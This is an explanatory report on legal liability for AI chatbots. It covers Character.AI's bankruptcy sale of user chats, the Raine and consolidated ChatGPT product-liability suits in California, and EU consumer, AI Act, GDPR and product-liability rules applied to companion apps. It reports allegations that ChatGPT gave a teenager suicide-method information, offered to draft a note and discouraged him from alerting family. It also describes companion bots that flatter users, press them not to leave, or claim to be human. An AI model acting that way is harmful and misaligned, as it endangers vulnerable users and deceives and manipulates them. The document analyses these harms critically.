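The company argued that its privacy policy already permitted the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). Both sides could be quoting the policy correctly, because companies often promise not to sell data and then, further down, reserve the right to transfer it if they sell the whole business. Whether that combination is deceptive depends on the overall impression it leaves. A teenager who read that the company doesn't sell personal information would probably not expect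 it to auction their chats. The promise also seems material, since many people would tell a therapist chatbot less if they thought a stranger might buy the transcript.

The states had more leverage here than in an ordinary lawsuit because the company could not complete the sale without the court's approval. Thirty-nine states and Washington, DC, first proposed nine conditions for handling the data. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, reported that the company's draft contract contained none of them. The states and the Justice Department's bankruptcy watchdog also asked for an independent privacy ombudsman. The judge at first only encouraged the company to consider one, but later ordered the appointment.

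Another concern was the buyer. On 14 November Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a one-day-old company, to make the opening bid of $10 million for the app and its user data. The contract named no parent company or investors. The judge approved the opening bidder on the condition that Character.AI name the bidder's backer, which was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

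Smirks and Pangs won the auction for Character.AI's consumer platform with a bid worth more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney separately won a non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property, plus certain legal claims, for $20 million. Character.AI says in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the deal is "not a sale of user data to a data buyer", because the new owner will keep the app running and users will keep their characters and chats.

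The announced terms exclude the accounts and data of users under 18. That is an important concession, whether or not the states' objection caused it, but it may not cover every child. A child who gave a false age when signing up could be recorded as an adult, and it is unclear from the announcement whether chats a user wrote at 16 are excluded if that user is now 18. The conversations of roughly 19 million other US accounts would go to the new owner. Smirks and Pangs says it will maintain Character.AI's privacy standards, and the court could make that promise a condition of the sale when it considers whether to approve it on 7 and 8 December.

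## What must an injured user prove to win a product liability case?

To win a product liability case, an injured user must generally prove that the product's design was defective, or that the company designed it carelessly or failed to warn about a danger. The user must also prove that this caused the injury. The details vary by state. California's rules matter most for chatbots, because OpenAI has its headquarters there and dozens of people have sued it in the state's courts.

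The best-known case is *Raine v. OpenAI*, which Matthew and Maria Raine filed in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. Product liability mainly covers physical injury, so Martin, the electrician who lost a night's sleep and paid for a subscription, would have little to sue for.

### Strict liability and negligence

Strict liability makes a company pay for injuries from a defective product even if the company was careful, while negligence requires proof that it took less care than a reasonable company would have. If a ladder rung snaps under a normal load, the buyer can win under strict liability by showing that the design was too weak. To prove negligence, the buyer must also show that a reasonable maker would have found the weakness, perhaps through ordinary testing.

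The Raines make both kinds of claim, but strict liability applies only to products. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI described ChatGPT in court filings as "a software-based service". In 2023 a California court dismissed a design claim against Meta because it considered Facebook more like a service, while a federal court in the same state decided to consider each feature of social media platforms separately. The judge in Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI took a similar approach to the federal court. The European Union has settled the question by including software in its definition of a product. If the court accepts that ChatGPT is a service, the Raines would lose their strict liability claims but could still argue ordinary negligence.

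### What the Raines allege, and OpenAI's answer

The family's law firm, Edelson PC, sets out their allegations in the *First Amended Complaint*. Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and soon told it about his anxiety. By March 2025 he was spending nearly four hours a day on it. When he said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it replied that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see". The family alleges that it gave him information about suicide methods and offered to draft a suicide note. When he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign at home so that someone would stop him, it allegedly urged him not to.

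The Raines blame several features of GPT-4o, the model their son used, including a memory that was on by default, human-like expressions of empathy, flattery, replies that invited another message, and constant availability. They also blame changes to OpenAI's rules for the model. In 2022, the rules required ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content. In May 2024, OpenAI replaced them with a rulebook called the Model Spec. It required ChatGPT to let distressed users feel heard, encourage them to seek support and provide crisis resources, but not "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI moved suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section about taking extra care.

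Edelson PC probably overstates the first rule, which it describes as a ban on any discussion of suicide. The 2022 text covered content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, and a teenager who says he feels hopeless isn't asking for such content. The later rules still barred ChatGPT from encouraging or enabling self-harm. If the allegations are true, ChatGPT broke OpenAI's own rules when it discussed methods with Adam.

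OpenAI answered the Raine family's lawsuit on 25 November 2025 and denied that it was to blame for Adam Raine's death. It said ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). It also said he had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT and had told the chatbot that people ignored his cries for help, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing".

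OpenAI's other main defence is that Adam misused ChatGPT. Its terms of use prohibited asking the chatbot for advice about self-harm, and the company blames any harm partly or wholly on his "unauthorised" and "unforeseeable" use, according to a Guardian article republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

### Is it less safe than people expect?

California's Supreme Court set out two tests for a design defect in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* in 1978, and an injured person can win under either. Under the first, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way.

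In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the court limited this test to situations where people know from everyday experience what to expect. Drivers expect a car not to explode while it idles at a traffic light, but they have no particular expectation of how a wheel assembly should behave in an unusual collision, so jurors must judge that design under the second test.

The Raines would compare ChatGPT to the exploding car. A parent doesn't need to understand language models to expect that a homework helper won't discuss suicide methods with a child. OpenAI could compare it to the wheel assembly, because few people know how a model should behave after thousands of messages. The family seems to have the better argument about the discussion of suicide methods, but a weaker one about ChatGPT's memory and warmth, which many users expect and like.

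OpenAI's terms of use probably don't help it much under this test. A company must allow for misuse it can reasonably foresee, and OpenAI can hardly call conversations about suicide unforeseeable when it had written rules for them. Someone who read that OpenAI forbids requests for self-harm advice might also expect ChatGPT to refuse them. California courts generally don't let a seller use contract terms to escape strict liability for a consumer's physical injuries.

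### Do the design's risks outweigh its benefits?

Under the second test, jurors weigh how serious and likely the danger was against the benefits of the design. They also consider whether a safer alternative was feasible, what it would have cost, and what users would have lost.

In many states, the injured person must prove that a reasonable alternative design existed. But in California, once the person shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. California's rule could help the Raines a great deal, since OpenAI holds the usage data and the results of its own experiments.

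OpenAI can't pass this test just by showing that ChatGPT is useful to hundreds of millions of people. If a safer version would have been nearly as useful, the actual design had little extra benefit. The Raines want ChatGPT to end dangerous conversations and direct people to real help, but jurors could consider other safer designs too.

| Design choice under attack | A possible safer alternative | What users might lose |
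|---|---|---|
| Staying in conversations about suicide | Refuse information about methods and, for a minor, alert a parent | Privacy, and for some teenagers the willingness to confide at all |
| Memory that is on by default | Turn it off for minors, or use it only to notice worsening distress | More personal answers |
| Human-like empathy | Drop claims of friendship and give regular reminders that ChatGPT is software | Some comfort |
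| Flattery | Test for it before release and train the model to disagree when it should | Little, though many users like flattery |
| Safeguards that weaken in long chats | Test long chats, and end the session where the safeguards start to fail | Continuity in long pieces of work |

The first row involves the hardest trade-off, because ending the chat could cut off people who confide in nobody else. The family's case is stronger if the alternative is a chatbot that keeps listening but won't discuss methods or encourage secrecy, because it is hard to name a benefit users would lose.

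OpenAI might argue that such an alternative was not feasible. National Law Review raises a version of this argument, quoting a 2025 statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that developers don't know precisely why a model chooses one word over another. A plaintiff therefore can't point to a faulty line of code, as they might with ordinary software. But a filter, a time limit or a longer safety test can make a chatbot safer even if no one can explain its word choices.

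Edelson PC argues that OpenAI already had the means to stop harmful conversations, because ChatGPT refuses requests for the full text of copyrighted books. The comparison is imperfect, since a request for a whole book is easier to detect than a disguised request from someone in danger. But OpenAI's systems often did detect the danger in Adam's case. Fortune (2025) reports that the systems classified 377 of the messages as self-harm content. The family alleges that they still never stopped a conversation with him, and that they gave the last image he uploaded a self-harm risk score of 0%.

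### What a careful company would have tested

For the negligence claim, jurors would look at how OpenAI prepared GPT-4o for release. The Raines allege that Sam Altman, the chief executive, moved the launch up to 13 May 2024, a day before a Google event, and that OpenAI cut planned safety testing from months to one week.

They also cite OpenAI's later report on GPT-5. GPT-4o had handled 100% of requests for self-harm instructions correctly in single-question tests, but the rate fell to 73.5% when OpenAI tested it in longer conversations. The drop suggests that the earlier tests missed a serious weakness, though it doesn't mean that a quarter of real conversations went wrong, because companies make such tests difficult on purpose. A jury could find that a reasonable company would have tested long conversations before selling a product built for them.

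OpenAI introduced parental controls the month after the family sued. In a strict liability claim, California law lets jurors consider a later safety improvement as evidence that the product was defective, for example to show that a safer design was feasible. They may not treat it as proof of negligence. Without this limit, companies might delay repairs for fear of seeming to admit fault.

### Failure to warn

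A product with a reasonable design can still need a warning. Under strict liability, the Raines would have to show that OpenAI knew of the danger, or could have known of it from scientific knowledge available at the time, and that ordinary users would not have recognised it. For negligence, they would have to show that a reasonable company would have given a warning. Either way, they would also have to prove that the missing warning helped cause Adam's death.

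On 26 August 2025, the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote in a blog post that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". It said it had learned this "over time" but didn't say when. If its staff knew before April 2025, the family would have good evidence of the first element. If they discovered it that summer, the family would have to show that OpenAI could have found out earlier.

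In its terms, OpenAI told users not to rely on ChatGPT's output as their only source of factual information. This warning covers mistakes, not the danger of safeguards weakening as a distressed teenager keeps talking to the chatbot.

Proving that a warning would have made a difference may be harder. Adam might have ignored a notice on his screen, so the family probably has a better argument about a warning to parents. His parents would have to persuade a jury that they would have seen the warning, understood it, and limited his use or looked at his chats.

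### Would he have died anyway?

In California, an injured user must prove that the defect was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm. A defect normally doesn't meet that test if the same harm would have happened without it. OpenAI's points about Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts and the people he said ignored him matter most to this question. His own messages support part of the company's account. Edelson PC quotes one in which he told ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11.

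That history doesn't settle whether the defect caused Adam's death, because most people who have suicidal thoughts do not die by suicide. A company can also be liable for making an existing condition worse. Since a death can have several substantial causes, the Raines have to show that Adam would probably have lived without the defect, not that ChatGPT was the only cause.

Research on chatbot users in general is unlikely to prove that a chatbot harmed a particular person. Suppose that, in a group of very troubled people, 10 would die by suicide without a chatbot and 15 die with one. The chatbot would have caused five of the 15 deaths, so the chance that it caused any particular death would be one in three. A family in a civil case must show a chance above one in two. To do that with statistics alone, they would have to show that the chatbot more than doubled the risk. These figures are invented,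 and existing studies can't provide real ones. Families therefore need evidence about the individual, and the Raines have a lot of it.

They allege that Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April, and that messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold. This could be because ChatGPT made him worse, as they claim, or because he talked to it more as he got worse. The replies that allegedly gave him information and discouraged him from alerting his family are more persuasive evidence, because they bear directly on what he was able to do and who could have stopped him.

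### When a person's own act breaks the chain

Even if the death would not have happened without the chatbot, OpenAI could argue that Adam's own decision was the legal cause. Courts traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that broke the causal link between a defendant's carelessness and the death. But in California, a negligent defendant can be liable if the injury it caused left the person unable to resist a suicidal impulse, and hospitals can be liable when they fail to protect patients they know to be at risk.

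OpenAI could also cite *Nally v. Grace Community Church*, in which California's Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that a church's counsellors had no legal duty to prevent a young man's suicide. His parents mainly complained that the counsellors failed to send him to professionals. The Raines say ChatGPT failed in that way too, but also that it actively made things worse, and courts are usually more willing to impose liability for that.

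The family's best answer is that suicide was the danger OpenAI's safeguards were meant to prevent. OpenAI had written instructions about suicide, so it would be odd to treat Adam's as an unforeseeable intervening cause. His age also helps the family's case, since courts expect less independent judgement from a 16-year-old than from an adult. If jurors thought he or other people shared responsibility, they could reduce the damages without clearing OpenAI of liability.

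### What can chat logs prove?

Chat logs show what a chatbot told someone before a suicide, whereas families in older cases often had to guess what the person had read or heard. Combined with the company's internal records, the logs can also show whether its systems detected a danger and what the product did next.

Counting words in the logs is less informative. Fortune reports that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, but a message urging him to call a suicide helpline would count as a mention. OpenAI's figure of more than 100 referrals could overstate how much ChatGPT helped him, because a referral does little good if a later reply undermines it. Jurors would have to read the messages in sequence.

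OpenAI says in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original lawsuit quoted selectively from the chats. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, so the public could not read them, and says the family later chose to keep only part of them sealed. The court can compare both sides' quotations with the full record.

The logs can't show what Adam would have done without ChatGPT, what happened in conversations away from the screen, or why ChatGPT gave a particular reply. To link a reply to a design choice, the family would need OpenAI's internal documents, such as records of why it changed the rules on self-harm or of experiments with different versions of the model.

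### The ChatGPT Product Liability Cases

In November 2025, lawyers for seven other plaintiffs asked California to coordinate their cases with the Raines'. Five of the eight cases concerned deaths, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The people who died were aged 16 to 48, and two were minors. One was Zane Shamblin, who was 23. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes his parents' allegation that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after its upgrade to GPT-4o.

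Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request on 3 February 2026. Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) combined 12 cases as the "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", or JCCP 5431, and recommended San Francisco as the site. One judge can now handle shared questions, such as whether ChatGPT is a product, and the families can share evidence from OpenAI. Each family must still prove what caused its own loss. OpenAI supported coordination. The order paused all the cases until a new judge took over, which may be why the Raines, whose case was the oldest, opposed coordination.

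OpenAI said in February that plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more cases, and it asked the public to reserve judgement, saying that first filings often leave out important circumstances. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the families, announced three more suits. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. His family alleges that ChatGPT presented itself as his philosophy mentor and romanticised death.

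Judge Ethan Schulman had 33 coordinated cases before him by 1 December, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The court does not appear to have set a trial date or ruled on whether ChatGPT is a product or whether it is defective.

### One conversation, two deaths

A federal case shows how much a product liability claim depends on the particular injury. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. According to Fortune, her estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in California state court, alleging that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and directed them at her. Soelberg's own estate sued OpenAI in federal court.

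OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the second case because it overlapped with the first. He refused in April 2026, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. His ruling lets the case go ahead alongside the state one but does not decide whether the allegations are true.

Seeborg reasoned that a design might encourage violence towards others without encouraging self-harm, or the reverse, so a finding about one death might not settle the other. OpenAI might also have known about only one of these risks, which matters for the duty to warn. One jury could therefore find OpenAI liable for the mother's death while another, considering the same conversations, finds it not liable for the son's.

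Other victims of users' violence have sued, including families affected by a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. The families accuse OpenAI of failing to report the shooter's conversations (Michigan Public (2026)). The company disputes claims about its internal decisions (OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026)).

### The verdict against Meta and YouTube

No jury appears to have decided a case like the Raines' yet. The closest comparison is a March 2026 verdict in which a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent towards a young woman who had used their platforms since childhood. She blamed features she said were addictive.

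The verdict shows that jurors can hold a company responsible for a design even when the user kept choosing to return. It is encouraging for the Raines, who allege that memory, flattery and replies that invite another message also kept Adam engaged.

It is less useful for their strict liability claims. The judge overseeing California's social media cases had rejected strict product liability in 2023, so the jury considered only whether the companies had been careless. The young woman was also alive to testify, so the jury didn't have to decide whether a suicide broke the chain of causation.

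The claims about what ChatGPT told Adam differ more from the social media case, because a jury can't separate advice about suicide from the words themselves the way it can separate endless scrolling from the videos. This makes it easier for OpenAI to raise a free-speech defence than it was for Meta.

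## What does European law forbid, and what does it miss?

A chatbot company facing a claim in Europe can't rely on the First Amendment, and one of the main European product laws explicitly covers software. Several European laws forbid manipulating or endangering consumers, but most apply only if a condition is met, such as a changed economic decision, significant harm or a medically recognised illness. A lonely adult who loses sleep and a little money to a companion app may struggle to meet any of these conditions.

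Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, found no EU law specifically about AI companions, though more general laws may cover them. Some of these laws are regulations, which apply directly in all 27 EU countries, and others are directives, which each country has to write into its own law.

### Unfair commercial practices

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans companies from misleading consumers, pressuring them or otherwise treating them with less care than an honest trader would. An authority must usually show that the practice is likely to make consumers make a "transactional decision", such as buying or cancelling something, that they would not otherwise have made. It does not have to prove that the company meant to manipulate anyone.

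The authority normally considers the effect on an average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. *Synthetic Empathy* (2026), a report by the European consumer federation BEUC and a law clinic at Sciences Po, argues that this test ignores how much more power platforms have than their users. The EU's Court of Justice softened the test slightly in *Compass Banca* (2024), when it accepted that cognitive biases can impair an average consumer's judgement.

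The test changes for vulnerable consumers, whom the directive defines as a clearly identifiable group that is particularly susceptible because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". If a company could reasonably have foreseen that a practice would distort such a group's decisions, the authority considers an average member of that group instead. This might have helped Thongbue Wongbandue, the retired chef who set out to meet a Meta chatbot, more than the American test would. Under the directive, it can be enough that the company should have foreseen the problem, even if it did not aim the chatbot at people like him. But an authority would still have to connect the deception to an economic decision.

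Martin, the electrician whose wife had left him, doesn't fit the definition well, because he was neither infirm nor especially credulous. In 2021 the European Commission, the EU's executive, issued guidance under which vulnerability can depend on a person's situation, but the guidance doesn't bind courts.

The directive's ban on undue influence fits Martin's case better. It applies when a company exploits a position of power to pressure consumers in a way that significantly limits their ability to make an informed decision. Authorities also consider whether the company knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair someone's judgement. Martin told the chatbot that his wife had left, and its replies drew on his distress. The company could argue that none of its employees knew about his situation. If a court accepted that argument, a company could exploit any misfortune as long as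 no employee read the chats.

The directive also has a blacklist of practices that are always unfair, many of them familiar from face-to-face selling. For example, a trader may not give consumers the impression that they can't leave the premises until they sign a contract, or tell them that the trader's job is at risk if they don't buy. A companion chatbot that describes grabbing the user's arm or begs the user not to go applies similar pressure, but probably falls outside the wording. BEUC also points to the list's ban on falsely claiming that a product can cure an illness, which could apply to companies that promote their characters as therapists.

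### Manipulation under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains two relevant bans, which have applied to all AI systems since February 2025. A company that breaks either risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The ban on harmful manipulation protects everyone from subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision. The ban on exploitation protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability or "specific social or economic situation", whatever technique the system uses. Under both, an authority must show that the system materially distorts people's behaviour, or has the objective of doing so, and that the distortion causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

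According to BEUC, the Commission's guidelines connect the word "purposefully" to the product's intended use, although the word seems to require proof of what the developer intended. That reading makes the ban more useful against chatbots that pressure users to stay when they say goodbye, if nobody planned that behavior.

According to BEUC, the Commission does not count loneliness or grief as vulnerabilities under the exploitation ban. A lonely adult would therefore have to rely on the ban on manipulation, while a 13-year-old could rely on either ban.

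The Commission's original 2021 proposal covered physical and psychological harm. The final law requires "significant harm" without listing types, and BEUC accepts in its analysis that psychological, financial and economic harm can all count. The summary of the same report is less accurate, as it suggests that the requirement often excludes psychological harm. Judging by the Commission's examples, BEUC thinks a companion chatbot causes serious enough harm when it creates dependency or addiction that could lead users to harm themselves or others. BEUC objects that this threshold allows manipulation that causes less serious harm.

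Some threshold makes sense, because otherwise a mildly manipulative advertisement could attract a fine meant for dangerous systems. But this threshold is hard to apply to rare harms. A company could cite the trial by Kirk and colleagues, which detected no effect on emotional health but was too small to rule out severe harm to a few users. It is unclear whether harm must be likely for an individual user or only for someone among millions of users.

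No authority appears to have fined a companion app under either ban.

### Telling users that they are talking to an AI

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has also required companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI by their first interaction. This duty took effect on time, even though penalties for high-risk AI systems are on hold (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Celebrating the AI Act delay?*). The Commission and national authorities began enforcement the same day, according to EUbusiness (2026, *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*). Fines can reach €15 million (Feleppa, 2026, *AI Act, scattano gli obblighi di trasparenza*), or 3% of worldwide turnover if that is higher.

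An authority can enforce this duty without proving harm. But a company doesn't have to tell users they are talking to an AI if that would be obvious to a reasonably observant person, and the Act doesn't require reminders during a relationship that lasts for months.

Disclosure also does little to prevent manipulation, since flattery swayed participants in Cheng and colleagues' study even when they knew it came from an AI. Wongbandue's chats already carried disclaimers when "Big sis Billie" told him she was real. A company could hardly claim to have informed users clearly if its character contradicted the notice minutes later, but the Act does not expressly forbid such contradictions.

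Tech Policy Press' *EU's Role in Teen AI Safety* points out that many chatbots fall into the Act's "limited risk" category, where this kind of transparency is the only specific requirement. The bans on manipulation and exploitation still apply to these chatbots.

### Italy's fine on the maker of Replika

European authorities have so far had more success using data protection law. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis, such as the user's consent, to process personal data. It generally needs explicit consent to process sensitive data, including details of someone's health, sex life or beliefs. People often tell a companion chatbot these details.

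Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the American company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data in February 2023, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. In May 2025 it announced a €5 million fine. According to BEUC, the authority found that Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing the data, had an inadequate privacy policy and did too little to check users' ages. The authority opened a separate inquiry into how the company trained its model.

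Replika had about 40 million users worldwide, so the fine came to roughly 12 cents per user. But enforcement may have had some effect. Over six weeks in December 2025 and January 2026, researchers for the BEUC report posed as vulnerable users of Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI. When they gave an age below the limit, Replika blocked the email address, while the other two let them try again with the same address and an older age. When they later hinted in conversation that they were underage, Replika asked them to confirm that they were over 18. The other two continued the conversation.

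The report does not show how well Replika checked ages before the fine, so this may not be a result of enforcement. The researchers still thought Replika encouraged dependency. Their evidence is limited, because they used a different invented user for each app and did not follow a fixed script. But a fine over legal bases and age checks might well leave a companion's affectionate behaviour largely unchanged.

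Italy's competition and consumer authority also investigated the Chinese developer DeepSeek under consumer law for not warning users clearly enough that its chatbot could invent facts. The authority closed the case in early 2026 after DeepSeek made binding commitments. The case did not address emotional manipulation.

### Is an app a product under the safety rules?

The General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, requires companies to sell only safe consumer products. A safe product carries no more than minimal risks when people use it in normal or reasonably foreseeable ways. Authorities can order warnings or recalls before anyone gets hurt.

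A product's safety can include its effects on mental health. The regulation's introductory recitals, which help courts interpret it, mention the mental health risks of digitally connected products, especially for children. A toy with a chatbot is clearly a product, although toys also have their own safety rules.

A companion app without a toy is a harder case. The regulation defines a product as an "item", and the definition doesn't mention software, so a company could argue that its app is a service. But the AI Act's recitals describe the regulation as a "safety net" for AI systems related to products that are not high-risk. That favours a broad reading, but it doesn't settle whether an app by itself counts as a product. If an app does count, authorities could act against a dangerous companion without proving that it had manipulated anyone.

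### Compensation under the new Product Liability Directive

The new Product Liability Directive will make it easier to claim compensation for injuries caused by software. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software as a product whether it runs on a phone or on the company's servers. A 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software, still covers older products. An existing companion app would probably stay under the old rules until its maker changed it substantially, and courts will have to decide how large an update counts as substantial.

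People can claim for death, physical injury and "medically recognised damage to psychological health". They could therefore claim for depression that a doctor has diagnosed, but not for a lost friendship or an unwanted subscription.

A claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. As in the United States, they don't have to show that the company was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts also consider how people will foreseeably use it, how it may change as it learns, and the needs of the group it is meant for. A companion marketed to lonely people might have to be safer for them than a general-purpose assistant.

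The directive makes proof easier in several ways, which matters because a chatbot company holds most of the evidence:

- Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court makes the same presumption if the product broke a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent that kind of injury.
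- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may only have to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company must then rebut it.

The directive's recitals exclude mere information, such as the content of an e-book. In *Krone* (2021), the Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that recommended leaving grated horseradish on painful joints for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

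A company could argue that a chatbot's harmful reply is also just information. As in the American cases, a family would probably do better to blame a missing age check or weak safeguards than the words themselves.

### One companion app under all these laws

Wren is a hypothetical companion app, for adults only, that an Irish company releases in January 2027. It tells users at sign-up that they will be talking to an AI. It remembers what they write, promises "one more thing" whenever they say goodbye, and charges €12 a month for unlimited messages.

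Suppose Martin lives in Ireland and uses Wren for three months after his wife leaves. He sleeps four hours a night, sees less of his friends and pays €36, but no doctor diagnoses an illness.

| Law | Possible claim against the company | Where the case may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Wren pressed a distressed man to stay and pay | He belongs to no listed vulnerable group, and the company may deny knowing about his misfortune |
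| AI Act, manipulation | The goodbyes distorted his behaviour | Lost sleep and €36 may not be significant harm |
| AI Act, exploitation | Wren exploited his loneliness | Loneliness is not a listed vulnerability |
| AI Act, disclosure | Wren did not remind him that it was software | The company told him at sign-up |
| GDPR | Wren used intimate details to keep him talking | He may have given valid, explicit consent |
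| General Product Safety Regulation | The design endangered his mental health | The app may not be a product, or the risk may be too small |
| Product Liability Directive | The design damaged his health | He has no medically recognised illness |

Consumer law gives him the best chance, because a payment is an economic decision and nobody has to prove that he became ill. He is unlikely to sue over €36, but if 100,000 users had each made the same unwanted payment, the total would be €3.6 million. EU rules on representative actions let approved consumer organisations bring a case on behalf of such a group.

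Other laws could apply if the facts were slightly different. If Martin developed depression and a doctor diagnosed it, he could try to claim under the Product Liability Directive. If he were 14, the exploitation ban would cover him, and the company's failure to check his age could break data protection law.

### What BEUC wants changed

BEUC wants the AI Act to recognise dependency and emotional manipulation as harms even without physical harm, and to set stricter requirements for the most immersive companion chatbots. For children, it wants effective age checks, parental oversight and limits on sexual and manipulative conversations. It also wants to ban chatbots from posing as licensed professionals.

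BEUC also calls for liability rules that ease the burden of proof and compensate psychological damage. The new Product Liability Directive already does much of this, though psychological damage must be medically recognised.

BEUC doubts that someone in distress, or under constant pressure from dark patterns, can freely consent to a company using their most private conversations. This is a serious objection to relying on consent, but a rule that distressed people could never consent would also stop them from using chatbots that help them.

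### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The Commission published its proposal for a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation and let the Commission itself investigate some large cross-border cases and fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the European Parliament and national governments have yet to take positions, and that the rules would apply 12 months after the final law takes effect.

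The proposal would make two changes that could help Martin. It would expressly count continuing to use a service as a transactional decision, so an authority could challenge a manipulative goodbye even if he never paid. It would also introduce a new definition of vulnerability that includes "any specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment".

*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) welcomes the recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026), Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, is more critical of the new test. She argues that tiredness, money worries or loneliness can change how people respond to commercial pressure. The recent end of a marriage would probably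 be grave enough to meet the new definition, but years of ordinary loneliness might not be, even though a companion app could profit from them for longer.

The proposal would also ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The ban would cover every trader with an online interface, while a similar ban in the Digital Services Act applies only to online platforms. A new blacklist of ten deceptive designs would include fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. A companion chatbot that keeps arguing when a user says goodbye might fall under the latter, depending on whether leaving a chat is the kind of decision the list covers.

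The rule on addictive features is weaker. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that it covers autoplay, endless scrolling, engagement streaks and certain AI interactions, but mostly requires companies to let users turn them off. The Commission considered and rejected turning these features off by default, partly because of concerns about disrupting business models and the consumer experience. In its consultation, 58% of people who supported EU action on addictive design wanted the features to be opt-in.

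An off switch is most useful to someone who already wants to stop. Martin was unlikely to look for it at 1 a.m., and he might not have found it, since the test user on Linky had to change at least four settings to stop the app's notifications.

### The proposed KIDS Act

The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, would give children stronger protection. Companion and general conversational chatbots that minors can use would not be allowed to simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". According to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*, technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen said chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors.

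Companies would also have to turn off a chatbot's memory of a minor's earlier conversations by default, except where safety requires that memory. Roeingh sees a difficulty, because the memory that makes a companion feel like a friend can also help it identify a child who mentioned suicide the night before. The exception allows for this, but companies would have to work out which memories safety requires.

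Roeingh also points out that companies would have to predict when a design will turn attachment into dependency, even though the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. Micro and small companies would be exempt from monitoring these risks after release. This could matter for companion apps, because a company with few staff can rent a model and reach many children.

### The case against adding more rules

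ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank, calls addictive design a "made-up category". It says that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and that the Commission has no clinical evidence that the listed features cause addiction. It also argues that a rule against "excessive" use could apply equally to books or television, and predicts uncertainty for businesses and arbitrary enforcement.

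ITIF has a point about the evidence, since even the trial by Kirk and colleagues did not show clinical addiction. But consumer law has never required proof of illness. Regulators can ban a pre-ticked box for an unwanted extra because it leads people to pay for something they didn't choose. Similarly, the manipulative goodbyes in the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues kept people from leaving when they had said they would. Calling chatbots "addictive" therefore goes beyond the evidence, but a rule against obstructing people who try to leave would not require proof of addiction.

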